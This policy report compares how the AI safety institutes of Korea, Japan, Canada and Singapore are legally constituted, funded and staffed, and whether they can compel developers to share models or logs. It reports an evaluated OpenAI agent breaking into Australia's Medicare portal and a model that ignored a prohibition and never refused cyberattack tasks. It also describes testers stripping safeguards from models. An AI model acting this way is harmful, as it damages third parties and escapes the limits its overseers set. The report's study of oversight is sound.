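# Legal forms of AI safety institutes in Korea, Japan, Canada and Singapore, and who can inspect or compel developers

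## What is an AI safety institute, and what separates asking a developer from compelling one?

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Korea, Japan, Canada and Singapore followed in 2024. Korea placed its institute in a government-funded research institute, Japan in a public corporation under ministerial supervision, Canada in a government department and Singapore in a university centre.

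Testing a model is legally different from making its developer hand over documents. A developer can let an institute test one model and remain free to refuse the next request. If it refuses, usually only a ministry or regulator with the statutory power to do so can compel it.

### What the institutes do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They do research, work on standards, and cooperate with industry and other governments. Most of this work depends on evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do and how it behaves, such as whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

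In some evaluations, Britain's AI Security Institute, which took that name in 2025, has novices or computer science undergraduates use AI and measures whether it helps them complete potentially harmful tasks. The institute never endorses a model as safe, and it withholds some results because they contain sensitive material. It gives governments an empirical basis for deciding whether, when and how to intervene, but does not intervene itself.

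Japan's institute focuses more on methods. It had about 30 staff in March 2026, compared with roughly 200 in Britain by its own count. Much of what it lists in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) is material for companies to use on their own systems: a guide to evaluation, a guide to red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) and a free testing tool that it released in September 2025. It also lists assisting the government as one of its purposes. *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists three activities for Canada's institute: evaluating advanced models, developing test methods and coordinating with other countries.

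The phrase "no regulatory powers" still needs to be checked for Canada, Singapore and Korea. When Araujo and colleagues wrote in October 2024, they had too little information to classify the Canadian and Singaporean bodies, and Korea was not yet on their list.

### From Bletchley to a network of ten

The AI safety institute model grew out of a British task force. The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and later turned it into the AI Safety Institute, according to Araujo and colleagues. The government launched the institute on 2 November, during the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it promised that the institute would test frontier models (the most capable at the time) before and after release.

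The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives two main reasons for a government to do this work itself. Developers did their own safety research, but to no common standard of quality. Tests that bear on national security also require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. Both are good reasons for a state to employ its own testers, but neither is an argument for giving those testers power over developers.

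Other governments quickly copied the idea and then linked their institutes in a network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources traces the network to a statement of intent from the Seoul summit of 21 May 2024, and the network first met that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run joint test exercises, and published the reports of the second and third at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. In December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members had just completed their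 first guidance on best practice when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Such guidance and test reports can improve an institute's methods, but they do not oblige any developer to cooperate.

### Five steps from asking to punishing

A government can ask an AI developer for something, demand information, enter its premises, issue a corrective order or impose a penalty. A request needs little legal backing. The other actions need more, because Korea, Japan, Canada and Singapore all have some form of the rule that a public authority may not impose a duty on a company or restrict its freedom without legal authority. In practice, that authority nearly always comes from a statute.

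An official making a request writes to the developer to ask for access to a model, test results or a meeting. The developer can legally decline, so the public body needs no special power to ask. The request only has to fall within the body's assigned tasks. Declining carries indirect risks for the developer, such as bad publicity, a worse relationship with the government, or legislation that makes such requests compulsory.

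British testing relies entirely on voluntary agreements, under which the institute sees models before release, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share their models, and they describe how shaky the arrangement looked in September 2026. The White House, according to a report in Politico, had asked American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, though the institute published a letter saying that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. If the press account is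 right, the interruption began with the US government rather than with unwilling developers. Washington had more leverage over the developers than Britain did, and Britain had no legal power to obtain the models anyway.

An information demand legally requires a developer to hand over documents or answer questions. A developer that ignores it, or answers falsely, usually faces a fine, and under some statutes prosecution. The duty has to come from a statute because a company is otherwise free to withhold its documents. The statute also has to settle matters that a voluntary request can leave vague, such as which companies must answer, which documents count, what the authority may use them for and how it must protect trade secrets. A developer can lawfully refuse a demand that goes beyond those limits, or challenge it in court. Even when a demand is valid, the developer does the searching, so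 officials see only what it finds and sends.

An entry power addresses that weakness by letting officials enter the premises and examine records or systems themselves. Without legal authority, officials who enter uninvited are trespassing, and searching a company's computers without permission may well be an offence. Legislatures attach conditions to the entry power, which can include a judge's warrant. A developer that refuses entry typically risks a penalty for obstruction. Some statutes also allow officials to enter by force, while others provide only the penalty. Entry powers are harder to use against a developer based abroad, because an inspector's authority ordinarily ends at the border and the logs may be on servers in another country.

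A corrective order is a binding instruction to stop or change a practice, for example to repair a safeguard or suspend a service. Because the order restricts an otherwise lawful business, the authority needs a statute to issue it, and the statute often requires the authority to find first that the developer has broken a duty. If no law requires a developer to test its models or keep records of the tests, the authority may have nothing to correct, even after an alarming incident. A developer that defies a valid order risks a penalty and sometimes a ban on the service.

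Penalties have the clearest need for a statute, because an authority may not punish conduct that the law had not already made punishable. A developer that refuses to pay a fine risks losing assets it holds in the country. If it holds none there, the fine may be hard to collect, and the developer's wish to keep doing business in that market may matter more than the size of the fine. Penalties also give developers a reason to comply with the earlier steps. If a statute allows an authority to demand information but sets no consequence for refusal, a developer that refuses has broken the law but is otherwise in about the same position as if it had refused a request.

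Legislatures do not always grant these powers together. One statute may combine a broad power to demand information with a small fine, while another may allow inspection only for suspected breaches of a narrow duty. It therefore helps to check each power separately, including which companies and conduct it covers.

### What the host body's legal form changes

An institute acts through its host body, the organisation that hires its staff, signs its contracts and receives its money. Some host bodies have legal personality, meaning that they can hold rights, make contracts and be sued in their own name. This is useful for testing because such a body can sign an access agreement with a developer, promise confidentiality and be sued if it breaks that promise. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and legal personality gives the host body no authority over a developer that refuses to sign.

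When a statute sets up the host body and lists its tasks, as with public research corporations and Japan's incorporated administrative agencies, the body cannot lawfully do work outside that list. A task such as "research on AI safety" allows it to test a model that a developer has supplied, but it needs a separate legal basis to order the developer to supply one, because being assigned a task doesn't give a body power over other people.

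A unit inside a government department, by contrast, normally has no separate legal existence and acts in its minister's name. Its officials may therefore be able to use the minister's statutory powers, if the statute allows it and the minister has authorised them. This can make a departmental institute look stronger than it is. Powers that legislators gave a minister for telecoms or product safety do not extend to AI developers merely because the same minister is responsible for an AI institute.

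A university centre starts with no public authority. It can do research, run tests by agreement, publish and advise. A government may designate it as the national institute, which changes its standing with other governments and perhaps with developers, but its staff still cannot demand documents unless a law gives them that power.

### The institute's powers and the powers beside it

An account of each country must therefore cover both what the institute may do itself and what the ministry, regulator or other authority beside it may do. An institute with no powers may work next to a ministry that can inspect and fine developers, while a skilled and well-funded institute may have no authority beside it with power over them.

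Some places combine testing and regulation in one body. The European Union's AI Office evaluates general-purpose models and also regulates the AI market, which is why Araujo and colleagues treated it as distinct from the British, American and Japanese institutes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued in 2024 that Britain's approach was failing to give appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe, and that new statutory powers should replace the voluntary system. Critics cited by Araujo and colleagues also worry that closeness to industry may affect the institutes' impartiality, and a tester that needs a developer's goodwill to see the next model does have a reason to go easy on this one. But legal powers may also make developers less open, since a developer may show less to engineers who can fine it. It is hard to know how large that effect would be, and it probably depends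 on how much the institute could compel anyway. Entrustment is an intermediate arrangement in which an authority keeps the power and has another body carry out part of the work, such as an inspection.

### A test case

Suppose a developer based abroad is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision. During the test, the agent breaks into the systems of a company in Korea, Japan, Canada or Singapore. The government there asks the developer for the model's safety test results and the logs of what the agent did and when, but the developer declines.

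This is plausible, because a related incident has already occurred. In June 2026, an agent that the American company OpenAI was evaluating broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, according to The Straits Times article *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The victim in that incident was a public agency, and OpenAI came forward voluntarily, though late. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August and e-mailed the agency on 10 September, offering supporting evidence, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The test case assumes that the developer makes no such offer.

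Several features of the case make it legally difficult. The developer is abroad, so a power that covers only companies with a local office may not reach it. The model may be unreleased, as OpenAI's was, so a law about products and services on the market may not apply. The government wants test results as well as logs, and a power to investigate the break-in might cover the logs but not everything the developer had learned about the model beforehand. Finally, breaking into a computer system may be a crime or a breach of data protection law, so the authority best placed to compel an answer could be the police or a privacy regulator with no role in AI policy.

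## What kind of legal body is each of the four institutes?

None of the four institutes is a legal person. Each is a unit, programme or centre inside another organisation, so a developer that signs an access agreement with "the institute" is signing with a research corporation, a public agency, the Crown or a university. Only Korea's institute has its own article in a statute, and the National Assembly passed that statute a month after the institute opened. Governments or public authorities decided to set up the other three, and could decide to close them without a vote in parliament.

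### Korea: an institute inside ETRI

Lee Jong-ho, then Korea's science minister, said in May 2024 that the government planned to open an AI safety institute at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public laboratory (Daum, *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*, 2024). The institute opened on 27 November 2024, according to *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea interview with its director, Kim Myung-joo. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, on 26 December 2024, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The institute therefore operated for almost fourteen months with no statutory provision of its own in force, which was possible because ETRI was already free to do research on AI.

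ETRI is a government-funded research institute, a public corporation established under statute and funded largely by the state. One Act governs ETRI and the other state-funded science and technology laboratories. The 2023 version (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2023) covers their corporate status and finances, guarantees their autonomous management, and sets rules for appointing and dismissing their presidents. As a corporation, ETRI can sign an access agreement with a developer in its own name, and its researchers are corporate employees rather than civil servants. Its president is appointed by the National Research Council of Science and Technology, the public body that oversees the laboratories.

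The institute is what Korean administrators call an affiliated institute. It sits under ETRI and has its own name, director and sections, but it is not a separate legal entity. Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party lawmaker on the National Assembly's science committee, thinks this structure makes it hard to recruit specialists and to evaluate independently. 김 (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea in September, in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, that Lee wants the Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act to make the institute legally independent, with control over its own budget and personnel. His proposal implies that ETRI now holds both powers. ETRI therefore presumably appoints the director formally, although the ministry that funds the institute is likely to take an interest in the choice.

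Independence also matters because ETRI, the institute's host, develops AI technology itself, so the institute may one day have to test a model that ETRI helped build.

### What Article 12 of the AI Basic Act adds

Under the first paragraph of Article 12, as the Assembly enacted it, the Minister of Science and ICT may operate an AI safety institute to secure "AI safety". The Act defines this broadly as a state in which people's lives, bodies and property are protected from AI risks and society keeps a basis for trusting AI.

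The second paragraph lists the institute's tasks:

- defining and analysing risks to AI safety;
- research on AI safety policy;
- research on criteria and methods for evaluating AI safety;
- research on safety technology and its standardisation;
- international exchange and cooperation;
- support for the safety measures that Article 32 requires of some AI systems;
- other AI safety projects that a presidential decree adds.

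The third paragraph says the government may, within its budget, contribute to the institute's operating and project costs. The fourth leaves the remaining details to a presidential decree. The Act has changed since then, but the version promulgated on 20 January 2026 still has an Article 12 headed "AI Safety Institute" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026).

Under Korea's AI Basic Act, the minister "may" operate a safety institute, so the minister has a clear legal basis for running one but can stop without breaching the Act. The government also "may" contribute money within its budget, which allows it to contribute very little. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Act as calling on the minister to establish, designate or operate several bodies, including the safety institute, which already existed. That is closer to the law than the introduction to the translation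 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, which slightly overstates the law by describing it as establishing a safety research institute.

Article 12 gives the institute more security than it had in November 2024. Officials can cite a statute when they ask the finance ministry for funds, and a future minister who closed the institute would face at least the embarrassment of leaving an article of the AI Basic Act unused. But the article does not make the institute a corporation. The law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes the minister as having overall responsibility for operating the institute, which is compatible with ETRI continuing to employ the staff and sign the contracts.

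The decree legally connects the minister's institute to ETRI's unit. According to *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology opened consultation*, from the tracker Digital Policy Alert, the ministry consulted from 12 November to 22 December 2025 on a draft with rules for designating and operating the institute. Designation would let the minister name an existing body as the Article 12 institute instead of founding a new one.

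None of the institute's seven tasks obliges a developer to cooperate. Article 12 is in the Act's second chapter, alongside the provisions for two other planning and support bodies, the national AI strategy council and the AI Policy Center. When the bill passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) likewise presented the institute as part of a "promotion system". The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that Article 40 gives the power to investigate developers to the ministry. The sixth task brings the institute close to regulation, because it relates to the safety duties that Article 32 imposes on operators of AI systems above a compute threshold, but the institute's role is to "support" that work.

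It is less clear whether the institute may evaluate models at all, because its third task is only to research how to evaluate them. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank generally sceptical of heavy regulation, urged the Assembly to amend Article 12 so that the institute could evaluate deployed systems.

The institute already evaluates models without waiting for an amendment. Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists safety evaluation among its main tasks, alongside classifying risks, developing a safety framework and building test infrastructure. The risks it considers include models that could help someone make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that could get around human oversight. Its director told 김 that it had evaluated the models in the government's programme for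 home-grown foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build), and had taken part in assessments of AI systems before Kakao, the Korean internet company, and the National Assembly began using them. Testing a method on a model with its owner's consent is easy to defend as research. The narrow wording would matter more if the institute wanted to examine a model against its owner's will, but it would need a new power to do that anyway.

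The rest of the Korea AI Safety Institute's work is advisory. Its *Organization* lists four sections: policy and international collaboration, safety framework and evaluations, research, and support. The policy section also covers AI risks in national security. According to its *AI Safety Policy*, the institute also offers consulting on AI safety, assessments of AI's impact and an information system on AI safety.

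In the November 2026 interview, Kim Myung-joo said the institute supplies evidence but neither permits nor stops a release. Companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict some of its functions. He said the main thing the institute still lacks is access to models before release, because companies do not give it access just because it wants to evaluate something. He wants to secure that access through diplomacy and new rules.

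The head of the institute also asked for a reporting and cooperation procedure so that Korea can obtain information and investigate when an incident abroad harms Korean users. He stressed the need for logs, which he evidently does not think he could get today. This is very close to the test case of the developer that refuses to hand over its results.

### Six evaluators and 8.9 billion won

In late September 2026, the Korean press published figures that Lee Jeong-heon had obtained from the ministry and the institute. The headline of Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) compared Korea's six evaluators with 34 people in the United States and 200 in Britain.

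The figure of six is accurate, but comparing it with Britain's 200 is uneven because the six are the technical staff of one office, while the 200 are the entire British institute. The Korean institute's evaluation office has seven people, one of whom works on law and norms, according to 김's article of the same day. The other six run models and test whether they can assist a cyberattack, give out dangerous biological information or be prompted to bypass their safeguards. A little over 100 people at the British institute have technical jobs, so comparing six with that number is fairer, though the gap is still worrying.

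The institute's budget for 2026 is 8.9 billion won. Lee's office put the American figure at about 23.2 billion won and the British one at about 121.6 billion, and calculated that a supplementary budget had raised Japan's "related" spending above 80 billion. The Japanese figure is the least reliable of these because "related" spending may include a good deal outside the Japanese institute.

Korea's institute uses five servers with graphics processors, two of which it rents from a private cloud company. Lee's office considers this too little computing power to test models with trillions of parameters thoroughly, or to test models running without their safeguards. No legal power would remove this limit, since the institute might have trouble running a foreign developer's largest model even if a court ordered the developer to hand it over.

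A second set of figures, from October, covers much more than the institute. Lee Ju-hee, another Democratic Party lawmaker, compared two parts of the science ministry's draft budget for 2027, and *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reported the comparison in the newspaper ETNews. The ministry plans to spend 6.149 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, such as models, computing and data, and 27.4 billion won on safety and trust, which includes safety evaluation, red teaming, work against deepfakes, and assessments of ethics and social impact. The ratio is 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024. In 2023 the ministry had no budget under the safety heading.

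Much of that gap comes from the 3.85 trillion won that Korea's science ministry wants for servers with graphics processors. Without them, the ratio would be about 84 to 1. Data centres cost far more than testers, so a large ratio does not by itself prove neglect. The safety budget is also growing by about 36 per cent in a year, which implies some 20 billion won for 2026. If the ministry counts the institute's 8.9 billion won in that category, the institute receives less than half of what the ministry spends on AI safety and trust. These figures are based on the government's draft budget, which the Assembly may still change.

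Lee Jeong-heon believes legal independence would help with the shortage. It would let the institute hire specialists without fitting them into ETRI's pay scales and priorities. But the British institute, which is part of a government department and also has no legal personality, is much larger because Britain gave it much more money. With funding of 8.9 billion won, the Korean institute would still be small even if it were independent.

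### Japan: a unit in an agency that METI supervises

Japan's government announced its institute in December 2023, and the institute opened on 14 February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). No new statute was necessary because IPA already existed. The agency worked on computer security and ran the national examinations for IT engineers.

IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, a type of public corporation that Japan introduced around 2001 to separate carrying out public tasks from policymaking in the ministries. Two statutes govern it. A general Act of 1999 makes every such agency a legal person, and the 1970 Act on Facilitation of Information Processing sets out IPA's purpose. In 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, had to amend the 1970 Act because the government wanted IPA to invest in makers of advanced semiconductors. Testing AI systems and writing evaluation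 guides fit much more easily within IPA's existing work on the security and reliability of information systems. A power to demand documents from AI developers would not fit within that work, so the Diet would have to legislate again.

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) supervises IPA. The minister appoints its head, sets its multi-year objectives, approves its plan for reaching them and evaluates the results. Within those limits IPA manages itself. METI therefore needs no new legislation to tell IPA to give AI safety more weight.

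METI shares the steering of the institute with the Cabinet Office, the communications ministry and other ministries and agencies through a council that sets its direction. IPA houses the secretariat that does the work, and the Japanese edition of the institute's annual report, AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), accordingly lists the secretariat as its author. The council gives the institute contacts across the government, but METI has statutory powers over IPA, while the other ministries rely mostly on agreement in the council. METI and IPA's own management carry out council decisions that involve IPA's staff and money.

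The form allows some flexibility in hiring, since IPA's employees are not national civil servants. *AIのリスクと安全性* (村上, 2025), a May 2025 presentation by the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, lists her posts. From April 2024 she was both director of the institute and an executive of the insurer Sompo Japan, and from April 2025 she was also chief data officer of Sompo Japan's parent group. This gave Japan a director with experience of using AI in a large company, but also one whose other employer buys and deploys AI. That is tolerable in a body that writes guidance, but would be much harder to defend in one that could fine companies.

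Japan's general AI law, passed in 2025, does not give the institute a statutory basis, though it would have been the natural place to do so. The Act, published in Japanese as Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), has 28 articles in four chapters: general provisions, basic measures, an AI Basic Plan and an AI Strategy Headquarters. It sets up only the headquarters and does not mention the institute. Article 16, on investigations and advice by the state, refers to the government in general.

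The Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted in December 2025, calls for strengthening the institute. A Cabinet plan commits ministries politically and guides their budgets, but it gives the institute no legal personality and no rights against companies. The next Cabinet can also rewrite the plan.

The government wants the institute to reach about 200 people in the long term. The intermediate goal is 60 this year, according to figures 김 reported from Lee Jeong-heon's office. The institute had 31 people in September, so it had hardly grown since March and still had to almost double. If "this year" means the Japanese fiscal year, it has until the end of March 2027. Extra money may well increase staff numbers only after some delay, because experienced evaluators are scarce and private laboratories pay them well.

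The government and IPA could close the institute by administrative decision, winding up its council and secretariat. Abolishing IPA would take an Act of the Diet, but closing the institute would not require that, since IPA operated for decades without an AI safety institute.

### Canada: a department with two partners

Canada's institute is the least distinct body of the four, and its work is split among three organisations. The federal government launched it in November 2024 under Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department responsible for industry, with C$50 million over five years from that year's budget. ISED leads the institute. The National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, carries out projects that the government directs, and CIFAR, a research charity in Toronto, funds work that academics propose.

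The four institutes differ considerably in legal form. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), which houses the Canadian institute, is a department of state under the Department of Industry Act. It has no legal personality apart from the Crown, the legal name for the Canadian state. A developer that signs an agreement with ISED therefore contracts with the Crown, which can make contracts and fund research without a special statute for each project. Parliament controls the arrangement mainly by voting on the department's annual funding.

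The National Research Council is a separate corporation under the National Research Council Act and an agent of the Crown. It has its own laboratories and scientists, and the federal cabinet formally appoints its president through the Governor General. It is well suited to government-directed projects because ministers may need to know by a certain date whether a model makes a particular kind of attack easier, and academics may not take up the question in time.

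CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is outside the government. It was running the research side of Canada's national AI strategy long before the safety institute existed. It receives its share of the institute's money under a contribution agreement, which requires it to meet agreed terms and account for its spending, and allows the government to audit it. A grant would carry lighter conditions once CIFAR had qualified. ISED can use the agreement to check whether CIFAR spent the money on AI safety research.

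Canada's arrangement helps research because academics can publish awkward findings without asking a minister. It makes confidential testing more cumbersome, because a developer that lets ISED see unpublished results has not agreed to show them to the Research Council or to a university laboratory with CIFAR funding, and each may need its own terms. The developer will also ask about the Access to Information Act, which lets anyone in Canada request records from ISED or the Research Council. The Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but someone has to argue that a given test result qualifies.

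Canada's institute has no founding statute. The Acts behind ISED and the Research Council are decades older and do not name it. Its officials, including whoever leads it at ISED, are public servants appointed by the department under the ordinary civil service rules. The government could therefore end the institute by reassigning those officials and letting the funding run out. It would still have to honour its agreement with CIFAR or terminate it on the agreed terms, and that agreement is probably the firmest legal commitment in the structure.

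Canada's C$50 million over five years averages C$10 million a year, or about 10 billion won at roughly 1,000 won to the Canadian dollar. This is close to the 8.9 billion won that Korea's institute has for 2026, but the Canadian money also has to pay for outside research, which leaves less for a permanent team of testers.

If Parliament gave the minister power to demand safety information from AI developers, the institute's officials could use it. No such power exists yet, so this advantage of being part of a department is hypothetical.

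### Singapore: a university centre with a second title

Singapore's AI safety institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a statutory board that regulates and promotes the telecoms and media industries, gave the centre this role in May 2024, when it was about two years old.

IMDA announced that an existing research centre would serve as the national institute, but transferred none of its own powers to it. This designation had no legal effect of the kind some statutes give to designation. Under Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, for example, the owner of a computer system has legal duties once the authorities designate the system as critical information infrastructure.

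The centre is legally part of NTU, which has been an autonomous university since 2006. NTU is a non-profit company limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders, and its members promise to pay a fixed sum if it fails. A developer would sign a testing agreement with the university, as a company does when it sponsors research there. NTU employs the researchers and appoints the centre's head. The state has indirect influence through research funding and the education minister, who appoints the university's board of trustees.

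IMDA and the centre divide the work roughly into policy and science. The centre researches how to test AI systems and make them safer, and works with researchers elsewhere. Korea's institute, for example, has studied the safety of AI agents with a Singaporean research body, its director told 김. IMDA writes governance frameworks, develops testing tools for companies and speaks for the government. It also has regulatory powers over telecoms and media. IMDA officials and NTU researchers both work under the institute's name, so a foreign developer may find it hard to tell whether the person writing to it works for the regulator or the university.

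The S$50 million often mentioned in accounts of Singapore's institute predates the institute. IMDA and the National Research Foundation, which funds research for the government, committed it when they set up the Digital Trust Centre in 2022. The money was for "trust technologies" broadly, including ways to share and analyse data without exposing personal information. The institute inherited the centre's staff, equipment and research, some of which is useful for AI safety. But the S$50 million was not committed specifically to testing advanced AI, so comparing it with Korea's annual budget or Canada's five-year funding would be misleading.

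IMDA could withdraw the designation or give it to another body, and NTU could reorganise the centre, without an Act of Parliament. The centre might stay open after a withdrawal, because it already had work to do before it was designated.

### The four forms side by side

In the test case, the letter asking for safety results and logs would come from ETRI in Korea, IPA in Japan, a federal department in Canada and a university in Singapore. The Canadian letter might worry the developer's lawyers most, because it would come from a minister's officials. In all four countries, the developer could legally decline a request that came from the institute alone.

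| | Korea | Japan | Canada | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 27 November 2024 | 14 February 2024 | November 2024 | May 2024, in a centre dating from 2022 |
| **Founding instrument** | Government decision; Article 12 of the AI Basic Act since January 2026 | Government decision; the 2025 AI law does not name it, the Basic Plan does | Government decision and budget funding; no founding statute | Designation by IMDA |
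| **Host body** | ETRI, a government-funded research institute | IPA, an incorporated administrative agency under METI | ISED, a government department, with the National Research Council and CIFAR as partners | Digital Trust Centre at NTU |
| **Who signs its contracts** | ETRI | IPA | The Crown, through ISED; the partners sign their own | NTU |
| **Main tasks** | Risk analysis, research on evaluation, policy and standards, support for Article 32 | Evaluation methods, guides and tools, assistance to the government | Evaluation, test methods, international coordination, research funding | Research on testing and safety; IMDA handles policy |
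| **Money** | 8.9 billion won for 2026 | Over 80 billion won in "related" spending, by a Korean lawmaker's count | C$50 million over five years | S$50 million for the centre, from before the designation |
| **Staff** | Six technical evaluators in an evaluation office of seven | 31 in September 2026; goals of 60 this year and 200 in the long term | Public servants at ISED and the Research Council; academics with CIFAR funding | University researchers, with IMDA officials alongside |
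| **Who appoints the head** | Presumably ETRI, as the employer | IPA, in agreement with the government | ISED, under civil service rules | NTU |
| **Who could close it** | The minister and ETRI; only the Assembly can repeal Article 12 | The government and IPA | The federal government | IMDA can withdraw the title, NTU can close the centre |

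## How do the institutes get to test models without legal powers?

An institute that cannot compel a developer can get access to a model in three ways. It can download the model if the developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. It can buy access like any other customer. Or it can sign an agreement with the developer for access the public doesn't get. Korea's institute had tested 42 models by August 2026, none of them before release, according to science ministry figures in Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026).

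### Downloading a model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so an institute needs no permission for each test, and the developer cannot watch or stop the tests. Testers can examine the model's internals, keep a complete log of what it does and retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. They can therefore measure what a criminal could do with the same download. They still do not see the developer's own safety results or records of how other people have used the model.

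Tests of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.AI released in August 2026, show how much outsiders can learn this way. SBS's *중 Z.AI 최신 모델, 모의 환경서 복잡한 사이버 공격 완수* reported that Irregular, which tests the security of AI systems, ran the model through 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios. The model completed three of them at least once and never refused a task. In a separate test, it ignored a prohibition and reproduced code it had memorised. The American standards agency NIST estimated that the model was about four months behind the best American systems. Any of the four institutes could run such tests without asking Z.AI if it had enough computing power, which Korea's institute may not have for the largest models.

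But the weights become available only when the developer publishes them. The French company Mistral planned to publish Mistral Large 4 on 27 October 2026 and gave cybersecurity specialists and government agencies access beforehand (민나리, 2026, Seoul Shinmun). An institute that Mistral had not chosen would have to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic never publish the weights of their most advanced models, so an institute can access those models only through services the companies control.

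### Buying access like any other customer

An institute with a paid account can send requests to a model and record the answers. If it builds the test environment, for example a simulated company with e-mail and staff files, it can also record every action an agent takes there. The account gives no access to the model's weights, unreleased versions or the developer's own monitoring records. The developer can also close the account, and its terms of use may forbid the simulated attacks that safety testers want to run.

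An ordinary customer also has to test the model and its safeguards together. Anthropic gave its Opus 5.5 model 50 simulated attack tasks, according to 민나리. Under ordinary customer settings, the safeguards stopped all 50 at the first step. With the permissions that Anthropic grants to vetted security testers, the model completed 34. These are the company's own figures, but they show how badly an institute with an ordinary account could underestimate what a model can do if someone gets around its safeguards.

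A foreign government can also block this kind of access. In June 2026 Anthropic barred foreign nationals from its most advanced models after an order from the US government, as Nam (2026) reported in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*. An institute in Seoul or Singapore could do nothing about such an order, even if it had good relations with Anthropic.

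| What the institute can see | Downloaded model | Customer account | Agreement with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights and internals** | Yes | No | Only if the developer agrees |
| **Logs of the institute's own tests** | Complete | Requests, answers and actions in its own test environment | Depends on the terms |
| **The developer's logs and safety results** | No, unless published | No, unless published | Only if the developer agrees |
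| **Unreleased versions** | No | No | Only if the developer agrees |
| **Versions without safeguards** | Yes, if the testers can remove them | No | Only if the developer agrees |

### What the four institutes have agreed with developers

An agreement can open up everything in the table, but the developer decides how much access to give. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank on defence and security, found that some outside evaluators get limited access through an interface while others see a model's internals or training environment, according to Mreža's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*. The think tank also warned that every additional route into a model gives thieves and spies another way in, often through a stolen password or an account that nobody closed. A developer that limits access may therefore have a legitimate security reason, but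 outsiders can rarely tell whether that is its real reason.

The Japan AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The institute describes it only in general terms, as cooperation for a trusted AI ecosystem, and does not mention early access to models. OpenAI had also signed an agreement with the institute before it signed one with Korea, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). But in March 2026 the institute still listed in-house capability for evaluating AI as something to develop. It also called itself a "virtual organization" whose many partners work under different rules for handling information, which would make it harder to reassure a developer that an unreleased model was safe with them.

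Korea concluded three agreements with foreign developers between April and June 2026, which 이나연 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, described for ZDNet Korea:

- The science ministry signed with Google DeepMind in April, and the institute is using that memorandum to discuss safety frameworks and test methods with the company.
- The institute itself signed with OpenAI in June. They agreed to share evaluation methods for high-risk fields and to test together for safety and false answers, using the institute's Korean-language data.
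- The ministry signed with Anthropic in the same week. The plans include red teaming of autonomous agents, tests for misuse in Korean and a quick exchange of information about cyber threats.

These memoranda mostly concern methods and joint work. IANS reported that the institute and OpenAI still had to hold a working-level meeting to settle the details, so the signing did not by itself give Korea's testers access to a model.

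The agreement with Kakao is more concrete. Under a memorandum of 28 September 2026, Kakao supplies its models, agents and computing infrastructure, and the institute does the testing, according to 심재민 (2026) of the news agency Newspim. Testing will start with language models, before and after deployment, then move on to agents and models that also handle images or sound. Finally, Kakao and the institute will build testing tools together. The reported terms of the three foreign agreements contain no comparable promise of tests before release.

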